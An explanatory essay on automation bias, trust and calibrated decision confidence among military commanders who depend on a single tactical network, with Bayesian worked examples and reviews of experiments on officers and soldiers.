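# Automation bias and decision confidence when military information comes only through a network

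## What is automation bias, and how does it differ from depending on one network?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other available evidence contradicts it. Early studies tested pilots in simulated cockpits. Military researchers took up the idea as armed forces began to run operations through digital networks that show commanders where friendly and enemy units are. Officers now make some decisions using information that reaches them only through such a network. Automation bias is easy to confuse with the related but separate questions of how this dependence affects officers' confidence and whether that confidence is justified.

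At night, a company commander's digital map might show a red icon, the symbol for an enemy vehicle, behind a ridge two kilometres ahead. The ridge blocks the view, no drone is overhead, the scouts are out of radio range, and the neighbouring company reports through the same network. The icon may mark a tank, the former position of a tank that left twenty minutes ago, or a friendly vehicle that somebody entered wrongly. With only the icon to go on, the commander can call for artillery or wait.

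### Errors, trust and confidence

If the commander fires and the vehicle turns out to be friendly, the commander has made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice or information from an automated system. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the company drives over the ridge into an ambush because the map showed nothing there. Omission errors are harder to guard against on a map because an empty patch looks the same whether a sensor has searched the ground or nobody has looked.

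*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces these errors to the user's experience, the design of the system and the rules of the organisation that runs it. In one of its cases, which involves no AI, the British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement despite substantial evidence against the system's figures.

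People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject an algorithm's advice when following it would have been better. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) notes that this often happens after people see the algorithm err, even where it still outperforms human judgment.

Trust is a person's belief that a source or system will perform as needed, while reliance is using it, with or without that belief. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment software was especially good at predicting a person's behaviour but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. The commander at the ridge may likewise rely on an icon they half believe, because they have no other information.

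Decision confidence, a separate concept, is how likely a person thinks their own decision is to be right. A commander can trust the map completely and still doubt that firing is the right decision, perhaps because there is a village behind the ridge, or can distrust the map and feel sure that waiting is correct. A survey question about whether officers trust a system therefore doesn't measure how confident they are in their decisions.

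Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the commander judges 50 icons over several weeks and each time feels 80% sure that the decision is correct. If 40 of the 50 decisions were right, the commander is well calibrated. If only 30 were right, accuracy was 60% and the commander was overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 46 were right, accuracy was 92% and the commander was underconfident by 12 points. A single decision can't show whether the commander is well calibrated, because a well-calibrated person who is 80% sure is still wrong one time in five. A network can raise confidence without doing any harm, as long as accuracy rises by the same amount.

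### What the network carries

A tactical network carries positions, written and spoken reports, images from drones and other sensors and, increasingly, recommendations. The US Army's Blue Force Tracker, which officers used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shows friendly units as blue icons on a digital map and carries text messages. Such displays feed the common operational picture, a shared display of friendly forces, enemy forces and terrain built from data that several units or sensors supply. Its purpose is to give officers situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening around their unit and what it means for the mission. An icon shows what is happening more readily than what it means for the mission. Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues concluded in *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, a US Army War College study of the invasion, that a blue icon usually didn't mean very much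 to an officer without a voice or text report.

Part of a network only moves messages. An Army leader named Ellis described the four tiers of Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's newest command system, in an account published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The bottom tier is transport, the radios and links that move "the ones and zeros". The tiers above it are integration and infrastructure, data, and applications. A fault in transport can delay or lose a scout's report, but a report that arrives intact still contains the scout's own judgment.

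At higher levels, software also interprets the information. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define data fusion as filtering raw information from different sources and combining it into relevant groupings before a user sees it. The software may merge two scouts' sightings into one icon, or show one tank seen twice as two. The commander sees the result and may be unable to see the reports behind it. Cummings and colleagues found a version of this problem when they showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The detailed display gave people too much work, while the graphical one, in which a search algorithm had already narrowed the options, left out detail they felt they needed to understand the problem. These results were preliminary and covered users' opinions of the displays, not the quality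 of their decisions.

A decision support system also offers a recommendation that a person can accept or reject. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing an earlier review of the research, report that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis.

A commander who believes a wrong icon has over-relied on a person if a scout misidentified the vehicle and the network relayed the report unchanged, but on automation if software fused two reports incorrectly. The red symbol may look the same in both cases. Newer designs could make the sources even harder to tell apart. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Next Generation Command and Control replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with unified data, on which every echelon from soldier to corps can run applications and AI. An officer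 with separate systems can check one against another if each draws on different information, but two applications that read the same data may agree simply because they share an error.

### Where confidence enters network-centric warfare

Network-centric warfare is the doctrine that linking sensors, commanders and weapons by network improves awareness, speed and combat results. Its official statement, the US Department of Defense's 2001 report to Congress, *Network Centric Warfare*, argues that networking a force lets its units share more information, which improves the quality of the information and gives the units a common awareness of the situation. According to the report, this awareness lets units collaborate and "self-synchronize", or coordinate among themselves without waiting for detailed orders, and lets commanders decide sooner. Better coordination and quicker command then make the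 force more effective in combat.

The Department presented these links as hypotheses. It conceded that they might seem obvious in the abstract, but said someone still had to find the conditions under which shared information becomes shared awareness. It named information overload as one thing that could prevent this. It also distinguished three domains. The tank is either present or absent in the physical domain, data about it exist in the information domain, and the commander at the ridge forms a belief and decides in the cognitive domain. The Department wrote that, apart from what people observe directly with their senses, everything they know about the world reaches them through the information domain, whose contents may not match reality.

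Confidence affects the step from awareness to decision, though it is not itself a link in the chain. A commander who believes the picture has less reason to hesitate. In the Department's own historical example, broken German codes gave senior Allied commanders confidence before the Normandy landings that their deception plan had worked. The research organisations EBR and RAND (2004) treated confidence more formally in a Pentagon briefing on how to measure network-centric warfare. They listed "uncertainty" among the attributes of shared awareness and defined it as a subjective assessment of confidence in that awareness. They listed accuracy separately, defining it as whether the awareness was precise enough for its purpose. Neither attribute measures calibration, which requires comparing how sure people were with how often they were right. The briefing's measure also covers only confidence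 in the picture, which is different from confidence in a decision.

Even when networked commanders become more confident, the network may be only part of the reason. Cammons and colleagues studied commanders who were very confident in their decisions. They attributed this confidence partly to the information the commanders had, but also to trust in subordinates, strong weapons and armour, and an ineffective enemy.

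The doctrine also promises both faster and better decisions. Confidence in the picture can plausibly speed up decisions by itself, but it improves them only if the picture is reliable. When the Army announced in July 2026 that its new system was ready to spread across the force, it advertised a vast increase in the speed of commanders' decision-making and of manoeuvre.

### Cummings's warning

Cummings and her co-authors, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that people would keep up. In their account, network-centric warfare turns the officer into a supervisor who deals with the world intermittently, receiving feedback and sending commands through a computer. They listed ten difficulties with this arrangement, including decision biases and problems of trust.

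They argue, roughly, that the conditions that make a network attractive also invite automation bias. Networks bring more sources, more data and a faster tempo. People under time pressure do not weigh evidence as decision theory recommends. They use shortcuts, such as holding on to a first guess or looking for facts that confirm it, and a solution the computer has already worked out is a very convenient shortcut. Cummings had seen this herself in a missile-control study, where operators relied too much on a decision aid that recommended a single course of action for redirecting missiles to new targets.

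Cummings and colleagues warned that operators sometimes trust automation while it is failing and sometimes leave good equipment unused, as soldiers in Afghanistan reportedly did with ground robots. Designers therefore have to build something that people will use fully without growing complacent. Displaying the computer's own confidence might help, though Cummings and colleagues cautioned that people reason poorly with probabilities. They called the assumption that better automation will naturally improve human performance "typical but naïve".

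The warning is limited as evidence about networks. It is a prediction of what would happen when automated aids multiplied across a force, and it rests largely on accidents and on simulations of particular aids. The prediction is reasonable, but the cases of automation bias behind it mostly involve people who had some other evidence to consult, and a commander with one network may have none.

### When there is nothing to check against

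Cummings and colleagues say that automation bias occurs when a person "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" because they accept the computer's solution as correct. This definition assumes that contradictory information is available, and Jovchevski and colleagues explicitly make it part of the concept. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if no contrary evidence is available.

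They also say that "available" evidence must be something a person with the expertise the role requires could recognise as contradictory if they made the effort. Information in the system does not count if reaching it would take an unreasonable amount of time or work.

Automation bias can be divided into a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the system without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it. An experiment in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated electronic system illustrates this. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no advice. One reason for the commission errors was that students looked at less of the information that could have shown them the advice was wrong.

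Strong automation bias means following the system despite knowing of contrary evidence. In one study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, they adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. Switching improved accuracy in 29 cases. In the other 38, about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, the experts replaced a correct assessment with a wrong recommendation, and only these cases count as automation bias.

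A reviewer objected that the experts may have been unsure of themselves, in which case deferring to the AI could have been rational. The experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust is a mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how well it performs, and that the user's self-confidence is not part of the definition. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but defers to an AI score, despite knowing that its data under-represent people with that kind of income. If the decision proves wrong, they would call it biased. The reply is persuasive about the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt this score. It is weaker as a general test, because well-placed trust also sometimes leads to wrong decisions, and counting only those will make it look like bias. The reply does establish that a rate of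 automation bias doesn't measure decision confidence, so we can't tell from the pathologists' 7% rate how sure any of them felt.

If the icon in the ridge example is wrong, the commander fires on a friendly vehicle. This is weak automation bias if a scout within reach on a separate radio could have identified the vehicle as friendly, but the commander never asked. It is strong automation bias if the scout had already reported that the vehicle was friendly and the commander fired anyway. The original example has no scout or second radio. The network is a sole networked source, meaning the commander's only access to the information, with no direct view, separate radio report or other check. In that case, the commander hits the same friendly vehicle without disregarding any other source.

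That commander may still be badly overconfident. Suppose icons of this kind are right 70% of the time, and the commander acts on each one feeling 90% sure. That 20-point gap can persist for months without one instance of automation bias in the usual sense. A source is over-trusted if a person believes it more than its performance warrants, and it is a sole source if the person cannot check it. The same network can be both, but a commander can also depend on a sole source and trust it only as much as they should.

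Kahn and colleagues describe automation bias more broadly, as over-reliance in general, and mention contradictory evidence only as a feature of severe cases. By their definition, the overconfident commander could be showing automation bias. The disagreement is partly about words, but the two problems need different remedies. Telling people to cross-check their systems helps only when they have another source to check against. A commander with a single network needs a second channel or, failing that, some knowledge of how often such icons are wrong.

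An officer who relies on one network can still sometimes find contradictions within it. The map may show that an icon is forty minutes old, or place a tank in the middle of a lake, and a competent officer could spot either problem. Ignoring it would be automation bias even with no other channel open. An error that leaves the picture coherent is harder to catch. The Department of Defense warned Congress in 2001 that forces could suffer a major loss of capability if an enemy penetrated or disrupted their networks. If an intruder planted a plausible enemy icon, it would look like any other to a commander with no second channel that might reveal a conflict.

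The usual experiments on automation bias are of limited use for studying a commander whose information comes only through one network. Researchers typically identify the bias by giving people access to correct evidence and watching whether they use it to check the system's output. When the network is the only source, people have nothing to check it against, so researchers have to ask them how sure they are and then count how often they were right.

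## How confident should an operator be when one network supplies all the evidence?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the confidence that a body of evidence justifies. It is easiest to apply with odds. A 50% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often such evidence appears when a claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false:

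new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose half of the unidentified contacts around the commander's ridge are hostile, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The sensor behind the red icon labels 90% of hostile contacts and 10% of friendly ones "hostile". The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10 = 9. One report therefore moves the odds to 9 to 1, and the commander should be 90% sure that the contact is hostile. The commander may still be less confident in a decision to fire, because of the village behind the ridge.

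An operator's confidence should depend on the starting odds as much as on the sensor. If only one contact in ten were hostile, the odds would start at 1 to 9, and the same icon would justify only 50% confidence that the contact is hostile.

Suppose a second sensor also labels the contact "hostile". If the two sensors' errors are independent, the commander can multiply again to get odds of 1 × 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or 98.8% confidence. But if the second icon is only a copy of the original report, relayed by the neighbouring company, it would have arrived once the original report was sent, whether the vehicle was hostile or friendly. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the justified confidence stays at 90%.

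Often the commander can't tell which of these has happened. If there is an even chance that the other icon is a copy, it would appear after the original report 95% of the time if the vehicle is hostile and 55% of the time if it is friendly. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, which brings the justified confidence to 94%.

### A fault that every report shares

The calculation so far assumes that the network carries every label correctly. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the network is faulty, and that a faulty network shows "hostile" half the time regardless of the truth. The probability of a "hostile" icon is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 for a hostile contact and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 for a friendly one. The odds are 86 to 14, so one "hostile" report justifies 86% confidence that the contact is hostile, instead of 90%.

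The fault does more damage when the commander counts on agreement. Suppose two separate sensors report over this network, and a fault would make both icons show the same label. Two "hostile" icons then appear with these probabilities:

- for a hostile contact, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.779
- for a friendly contact, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

The odds are about 13 to 1, or 93%, compared with 98.8% if the network were sound. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possible fault. The probability that both sensors make the same mistake about a friendly vehicle by chance is 0.009, while the probability that a network fault causes that mistake is 0.05. Adding sensors can reduce the first probability but not the second.

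| Matching "hostile" reports | Separate sensors, sound network | Copies of one report, sound network | Separate sensors, 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 90% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% | 93.3% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 90% | 92.1% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90% | 87.9% |

If the network itself may be faulty, justified confidence peaks at three matching reports and then falls. Even good sensors are wrong one time in ten, so ten of them usually won't all agree. A stuck network makes every report match, so ten matching reports raise the chance that the network is faulty from 10% to 24%.

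Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect for police line-ups. They took from earlier experiments the rates at which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect (52%) and an innocent one (about 13%), and assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt were even beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could justify 95% certainty of guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 were this badly run, confidence in guilt would peak at five unanimous witnesses, and ten would justify less confidence than three.

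A dissenting report can therefore strengthen a case. If nine icons are labelled "hostile" and one "friendly", the ridge network can't be stuck, because a stuck network would have given all ten the same label. The odds in favour of "hostile" jump to more than 40 million to 1. Real faults are less tidy, so that figure shouldn't be taken literally, but the odds do rise. Gunn and colleagues found the idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit.

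A report over a second network helps far more than extra reports over the first. Suppose the second network has an independent 10% chance of the same kind of fault. Each report alone gives odds of about 6.1 to 1. Together they give odds of nearly 38 to 1, or a probability of 97.4%, which no number of matching reports over the original network could reach.

### How one report becomes two

The commander needs to know which reports come from separate observers to apply these rules, and a network can easily hide that. For example, a scout sees one vehicle, radios company headquarters and texts battalion headquarters, and each headquarters enters an icon for it. If the entries differ by a hundred metres and four minutes, software or a hurried officer may conclude that two people saw the same vehicle.

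Exchanges between computers can also inflate confidence without any human error. Suppose company A's software puts the odds that the contact is hostile at 9 to 1 and sends this estimate to company B, which has no information of its own. B's software adopts the estimate and later sends it back. If A's software treats the message as independent evidence, it multiplies 9 by 9 and reaches 81 to 1, even though nobody has looked at the vehicle since the original sighting. To avoid this, the software needs a record of where each estimate came from, which an icon or percentage alone doesn't provide.

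Relaying a report adds evidence when the person who relays it also checks it. Suppose a battalion intelligence officer passes on every correct "hostile" report but stops half of the wrong ones. The odds that a report passed on by the officer is correct are then 18 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, or about 95%. A repeated report can therefore add anything from no evidence to as much as a second sighting would, depending on how well people checked it before passing it on.

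### The value of sharing in the RAND model

Network-centric warfare rests on the claim that sharing information improves decisions. Perry and Moffat (2004), in RAND's *Information Sharing Among Military Headquarters*, built a mathematical model to put a number on the improvement. It scores a headquarters' "knowledge" from 0, no understanding, to 1, perfect understanding. The score comes from information entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty a probability distribution contains. For one quantity with bell-shaped uncertainty, such as a tank's distance along a road, the formula comes to

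knowledge = 1 − (variance of the estimate ÷ largest plausible variance)

where variance is the square of the typical error. If the typical error could be as large as 1,000 metres, and one report has a typical error of 400, knowledge is 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Averaging four independent reports of that quality halves the error to 200 metres and raises the score to 0.96. Four copies of one report leave the error at 400 metres, but software that mistook them for separate reports would still compute 0.96.

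Perry and Moffat write that "the more reports confirming a given pattern, the less uncertainty remains". This holds for separate reports. Their measure of redundancy's benefit adds up the assessed reliability of each source, so an analyst who lists a relay as another source counts the same sighting twice, unless the analyst manually lowers the relay's assessed reliability.

The model can represent a fault that shifts every report the same way. Perry and Moffat call this bias, and a fuller version of the formula adds its square to the variance. If a network moved every position 500 metres east, the reports would cluster tightly in the wrong place. An officer can see how tightly they cluster but needs the true position to measure the shift. Analysts know the true position in a simulation, but the commander behind the ridge doesn't.

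Sharing also helps when two facts about the world are correlated, because one observation can then fill a gap in another. In one of Perry and Moffat's examples, a defending ship knows an incoming missile's speed but not its type. Using an invented table of how often each of three missile types flies at each speed, they calculate that speed supplies 0.222 units of information about type, roughly a fifth of the initial uncertainty. But when the errors in two reports about the same thing are correlated, the reports' agreement is weaker evidence.

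In the model, a network with a moderate flow of information scores better than one with very little or a great deal. Information that a headquarters doesn't need carries a penalty from the start, because somebody has to sort through it. Extra reports of needed information carry little penalty at first, but past some point the penalty rises steeply.

In *Quantifying the Benefit of Shared Information*, Gardener and Moffat used the model to compare three ways of supplying ammunition to ten simulated British logistics units over 24 hours of combat. In the first, headquarters sent ammunition according to planned rates of use. In the second, each unit's own demand set its supply. In the third, demand also set supply, but the units were grouped into three clusters and shared their figures within each cluster. The first two scored about the same overall, and the third scored clearly higher. Three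 attack helicopter regiments had used ammunition in similar patterns, so figures from one improved the estimates for the others.

This is decent evidence that shared information *can* support better estimates, but not evidence about how confident people feel. Perry and Moffat describe their score as capturing the degree of confidence with which a headquarters knows the facts. They calculate it from the information, without asking any officer, so it measures how sure a perfectly rational headquarters could be, provided that the analyst has described the sources correctly.

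### Why people depart from the standard

Real people form confidence in other ways, and one influence is how consistent the evidence is. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, argued that people predict whatever outcome most resembles the evidence, and feel more confident the closer the resemblance. Consistent evidence closely resembles a single outcome, so people are more confident predicting a B average for a student with two Bs than for a student with an A and a C.

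Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that the scores in one pair were highly correlated and the scores in the other were not. Participants were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, across the whole range of predicted grades (t = 4.80, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance).

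People were more confident when the two tests closely tracked each other, even though the second test then adds little to the first. If each test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades, two unrelated tests together have a correlation of 0.57 with grades, but two tests that correlate 0.8 with each other reach only 0.42. Kahneman and Tversky called this confidence in poor predictions the "illusion of validity". They measured how confident people felt but derived the accuracy from statistical theory, so the experiment does not give a calibration score.

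Looking for consistency is reasonable. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, shows that agreement between witnesses should make each of them more believable. In one of its examples, two witnesses agree and a third contradicts them. Although all three are equally prone to lie, the calculation gives 83% belief in each of the two who agree and 76% in the third. People make a mistake when they give the same credit to reports that agree because they share a source.

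People may rely too heavily on evidence even when they know it is weak. Kahneman and Tversky describe experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board who predicted candidates' final grades at officer school. The officers knew from research that their predictions were only modestly accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4, so they should have kept their predictions close to the average. Instead, across more than 200 cases, they predicted very good grades as often as such grades actually occurred. This measured how extreme their predictions were, and nobody asked how sure they felt.

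#### Strength over reliability

In *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force that includes a manuscript written with Dale Griffin, Tversky (1990) proposed a broader explanation. People focus on the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and give too little attention to its weight (how much of it there is or how credible its source is). A glowing letter of recommendation impresses a reader even if its writer barely knows the candidate.

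Tversky and Griffin asked 16 Stanford students to imagine a coin that lands on one side three times out of five when spun, without knowing which side. The students saw results from 12 sets of spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both have a surplus of five, so both justify 88% confidence that the coin favours heads. The students' median answer was 92.5% for the five spins and 60% for the 33. Across all the sets, the strength of the evidence (how lopsided the results were) had nearly six times as much influence as its weight (the number of spins), whereas Bayes' rule would give them equal influence.

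Although the sample is tiny, the theory explains why people are overconfident when they have a little striking evidence and underconfident when they have a lot of mildly favourable evidence. An operator may therefore be too confident in a clear red icon from a single poor sensor, which resembles the five spins, and not confident enough in a long log of mixed readings that lean towards "hostile", which resembles the 33 spins.

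In another of their experiments, 40 students largely overlooked the starting odds. When only one coin in ten favoured heads, seven heads in ten spins justified 36% confidence that the coin being spun was one of them, but the median answer was 60%. When nine coins in ten favoured heads, five heads in ten spins gave no evidence either way, so the justified figure stayed at 90%, but the median answer was again 60%. A commander who reasons this way will trust a red icon too much in an area full of friendly vehicles.

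People also look at how well evidence fits the idea they have in mind and neglect how well it fits the alternative. Tversky and Griffin gave 50 students a result of seven heads in 12 spins and asked how confident they were that it came from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The result justified 54% confidence if the only alternative was a coin that lands heads half the time, and 95% if the alternative was one that lands heads a quarter of the time. The students' median answers were 55% and 65%. An operator on the ridge would naturally ask how often the sensor recognises an enemy tank, but may easily forget to ask how often it labels a friendly one "hostile". If that rate were 45% instead of 10%, one report would justify only 67% confidence.

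These coin experiments compare people's confidence with a formula, but Tversky and Griffin also compared confidence with real outcomes. They asked 111 undergraduates to predict events over the following two weeks, such as football results. Average confidence was 77% and accuracy was 62%. Another 60 students predicted their own answers to an opinion poll they would take months later. Their confidence was 81% and their accuracy was 87%. Tversky and Griffin suggest that people have strong impressions but little solid knowledge about future events, and weaker impressions but more solid knowledge about themselves. This explanation fits the theory, although nobody can measure the strength and weight of the evidence separately in such cases.

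#### Repetition from one origin

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) came closest to testing the relayed report. In each of five online experiments, 240 American adults read short texts on a question and rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. One group read one text against the claim and four in favour, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same mix, but all four favourable texts cited the same expert. A comparison group read one text on each side. If people counted only original sources, the second group would have answered like the comparison group.

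The group that read one expert cited four times answered almost exactly like the group that read four experts. On whether Japan's economy would keep improving, four experts raised agreement by 15 points over the comparison group, and one expert cited four times raised it by 13. Failure to notice the repetition doesn't explain this, because participants identified the experts they had read about much better than chance. The result also held when the texts were student essays that all contained the same six facts (12 points against 11), and when participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating (14 against 11).

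The illusion may be less complete than these averages suggest. In the experiment where people identified sources first, Yousif and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings and found that one repeated expert persuaded people less than four experts did, though still more than one text. They got the same pattern when they reran the experiment. In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that separate sources are more believable. Among them, four experts added 20 points and one repeated expert added 14. The gap was not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

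Participants may also have had a reason to give weight to repetition. When four journalists cite the same expert, each may have judged that expert to be the best available, and those judgments would add some evidence, much as the intelligence officer's check adds something to a relayed report. Yousif and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the effect, even with the students' essays.

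Their last experiment matters most for soldiers. The texts were about whether someone had seen a bear at a school. Four separate witnesses raised agreement by 23 points, but four articles citing one witness raised it by only 4. People evidently understand that four reports of one sighting are not four sightings. A report of a tank is much more like the bear sighting than like a claim about the Japanese economy, so a commander who can see that four icons come from one scout may discount them quite well. An assessment that the enemy intends to attack at dawn is more like the claim about the economy, so repetition is more likely to inflate confidence in it.

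Yousif and colleagues' participants could always see who the original source was. An officer looking at fused icons often can't, and knowing to discount reports that share a source doesn't help when the display hides the shared source.

### What the theories predict for operators

Operators are likely to be overconfident when the network shows a coherent picture. People feel surer when reports are consistent, and relying on one network tends to make reports consistent, because copies always agree and software that merges reports removes disagreements before anyone sees them. In the ridge example, suppose the network has a 10% chance of a fault and the commander receives one report and a copy of it. The commander is justified in being 86% sure. A commander who mistakes the copy for a separate sighting and ignores the possibility of a fault will be 98.8% sure, which is about 13 points too high.

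Operators will probably be underconfident when they doubt the channel more than its record warrants. If the commander believes that the network is faulty 40% of the time, when the true figure is 10%, one report will leave the commander 74% sure instead of 86%. Two separate sensors that agree will raise this to only 77%, when 93% would be right. Tversky and Griffin's theory suggests that such doubt could arise because people respond more to the strength of evidence (how striking it is) than to its weight (how reliable it is). One memorable failure, such as an icon that put a friendly platoon in the wrong valley, could therefore influence the commander more than several hundred unremarkable correct icons, which have much greater weight.

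The two errors can also nearly cancel. A commander might accept the 40% fault rate but count the copy as a separate report over a separate channel. Each report would then seem to give odds of 74 to 26, and multiplying the two sets of odds gives 89% confidence, only three points above the justified 86%. The commander would look well calibrated in an experiment that used only this kind of case, but would misjudge cases where the reports really were separate or the network had a different record.

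## What happens to confidence when trials vary the information a network supplies?

In combat, a network is only one of many possible reasons for an officer's confidence. In a trial, researchers can change the information while keeping the mission and the enemy the same. But few trials have asked participants how likely their decisions were to be right. Most asked similar questions, such as how well participants thought they had performed or how easily they understood events. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) report in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that testers have no single standard measure even for situational awareness, which tests of military systems commonly require.

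### Better information without more confidence

One of the oldest trials measured decision confidence. Lands (1980), in *Effects of information quality on decision making*, asked 30 military officers to plan the evacuation of 200 people from the US embassy in Botswana during an imaginary rebellion. The officers each worked alone, using only a packet of documents that Lands told them contained all the information available.

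Half of the officers received the kind of information that Lands expected automated reporting to supply in future. They knew where the aircraft carrier was, that the border and the capital's airport were closed, and that no other airport was usable. The other half received information of the quality commanders usually had at the time. They had only a vague position for the carrier, could not be certain that the border was closed, and had no information about the state of the airports. Lands scored the plans for speed and risk. Flying people straight out of the embassy by helicopter scored best, and driving them unprotected to the airport or the border scored zero.

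The better-informed officers' plans averaged 10.75 points for quality, and the others' averaged 5.73. But the two groups barely differed in their confidence in the decision, which they rated from 1 to 5. Measured in standard deviations (the typical spread among individuals), the gap was about 2.2 for plan quality and 0.1 for confidence.

The officers with the poor packet were no less sure than the others, so their confidence didn't follow the quality of the evidence. They may not have noticed what was missing, since a packet that doesn't mention the airport gives no hint that rebels have seized it. The result also fits Tversky and Griffin's theory that people respond to what the evidence suggests and neglect how good it is.

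Within each group, officers with better plans tended to be more confident. The correlation was 0.57 among the poorly informed and 0.44 among the well informed, though the second was not statistically significant. Officers may therefore have had some sense of how good their plan was given their packet, but little sense of how good the packet was. Lands preferred the explanation that officers who arrived relaxed and positive both felt more confident and worked better. One officer read two paragraphs and said he was a helicopter man who would use helicopters whatever the situation, which happened to be the right choice.

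With 15 officers in each group, Lands could easily have missed a difference in confidence of half a standard deviation. The officers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 rather than as a probability, so nobody can say whether either group was overconfident. Still, this is the most direct evidence available on officers with a single source, and it suggests that their confidence may stay the same when the source gets much worse.

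### Two platoons with different networks

Bowman and Thomas (2009), in *Cognitive Impact of a C4ISR Tactical Network*, ran a much larger trial outdoors. C4ISR is military shorthand for command, communications and surveillance systems. They organised 39 soldiers from an infantry regiment at Fort Benning, Georgia, into two reconnaissance platoons and a company headquarters, and sent them to find a live, scripted enemy force.

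Both platoons had radios, digital maps in their vehicles and a small ground robot with a camera. The integrated platoon could send the robot's pictures over the network to other soldiers. In the stand-alone platoon, only the robot's operator saw the pictures, so the operator had to describe them by voice. The platoons differed only in degree, because the stand-alone platoon's leaders also carried laptops that showed friendly positions and enemy sightings and handled text messages.

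After each mission, the soldiers rated their satisfaction with their own performance on a 100-point scale as part of a standard workload questionnaire. The stand-alone platoon averaged 74.4 and the integrated platoon 53.0. The stand-alone platoon also rated its network significantly higher for communication, dependability and trust.

The integrated platoon's reports were no better, however. The non-commissioned officer who led the enemy force knew where his people had been, and he scored each report low, medium or high. He gave a medium or high score to 92% of the integrated platoon's 37 reports and 88.5% of the stand-alone platoon's 35. The integrated platoon had three low-scoring reports and the stand-alone platoon had four, which is not a significant difference.

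Satisfaction with a mission is different from confidence in a decision, so the comparison doesn't show that the fuller network made soldiers underconfident. A scout whose screen goes blank may be dissatisfied with the mission but still be sure, correctly, that the vehicle he reported was a truck. The two platoons also differed in several ways besides how their sensors were integrated.

The integrated platoon had worse equipment than the stand-alone platoon. Its scouts wore a text display on the forearm, and their comments include "Device did not work at all" and a complaint that two out of three devices neither sent nor received. One soldier never knew who had written the messages he received, so he couldn't have told a fresh sighting from a relayed one. The stand-alone platoon also complained about its laptops, but the laptops mostly worked.

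The integrated platoon also suffered most of the simulated cyberattacks. The researchers had planned to attack both platoons equally but concentrated on the integrated one because signals took so long to reach the stand-alone platoon's network. Bowman and Thomas name the attacks and the faulty devices as likely reasons for the lower trust.

The samples were also small, with 36 soldiers in the comparison of self-rated performance and, judging by the statistics, only 15 in the comparison of trust. The observations were not independent, because soldiers in one platoon share leaders, missions and morale. Each set of equipment went to a single platoon, and the platoons did not swap equipment halfway through, so any lasting difference between them would look like an effect of the network. For instance, the stand-alone platoon was younger and less experienced, and Bowman and Thomas wonder whether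 this made it more open to new devices.

The trial therefore gives decent evidence that soldiers' opinion of their own performance can fail to match the quality of their reports, but very little evidence about how integrating sensors affects confidence. It can't show how much either network improved awareness, because every platoon used a network.

#### Accurate reports that arrived late

On average, a written report took 6 minutes and 11 seconds to reach the network's displays, long enough for a vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour to cover about two kilometres. The network caused some of the delay, but soldiers also had to combine sightings and type them up, and at least two minutes usually passed before anyone sent the report.

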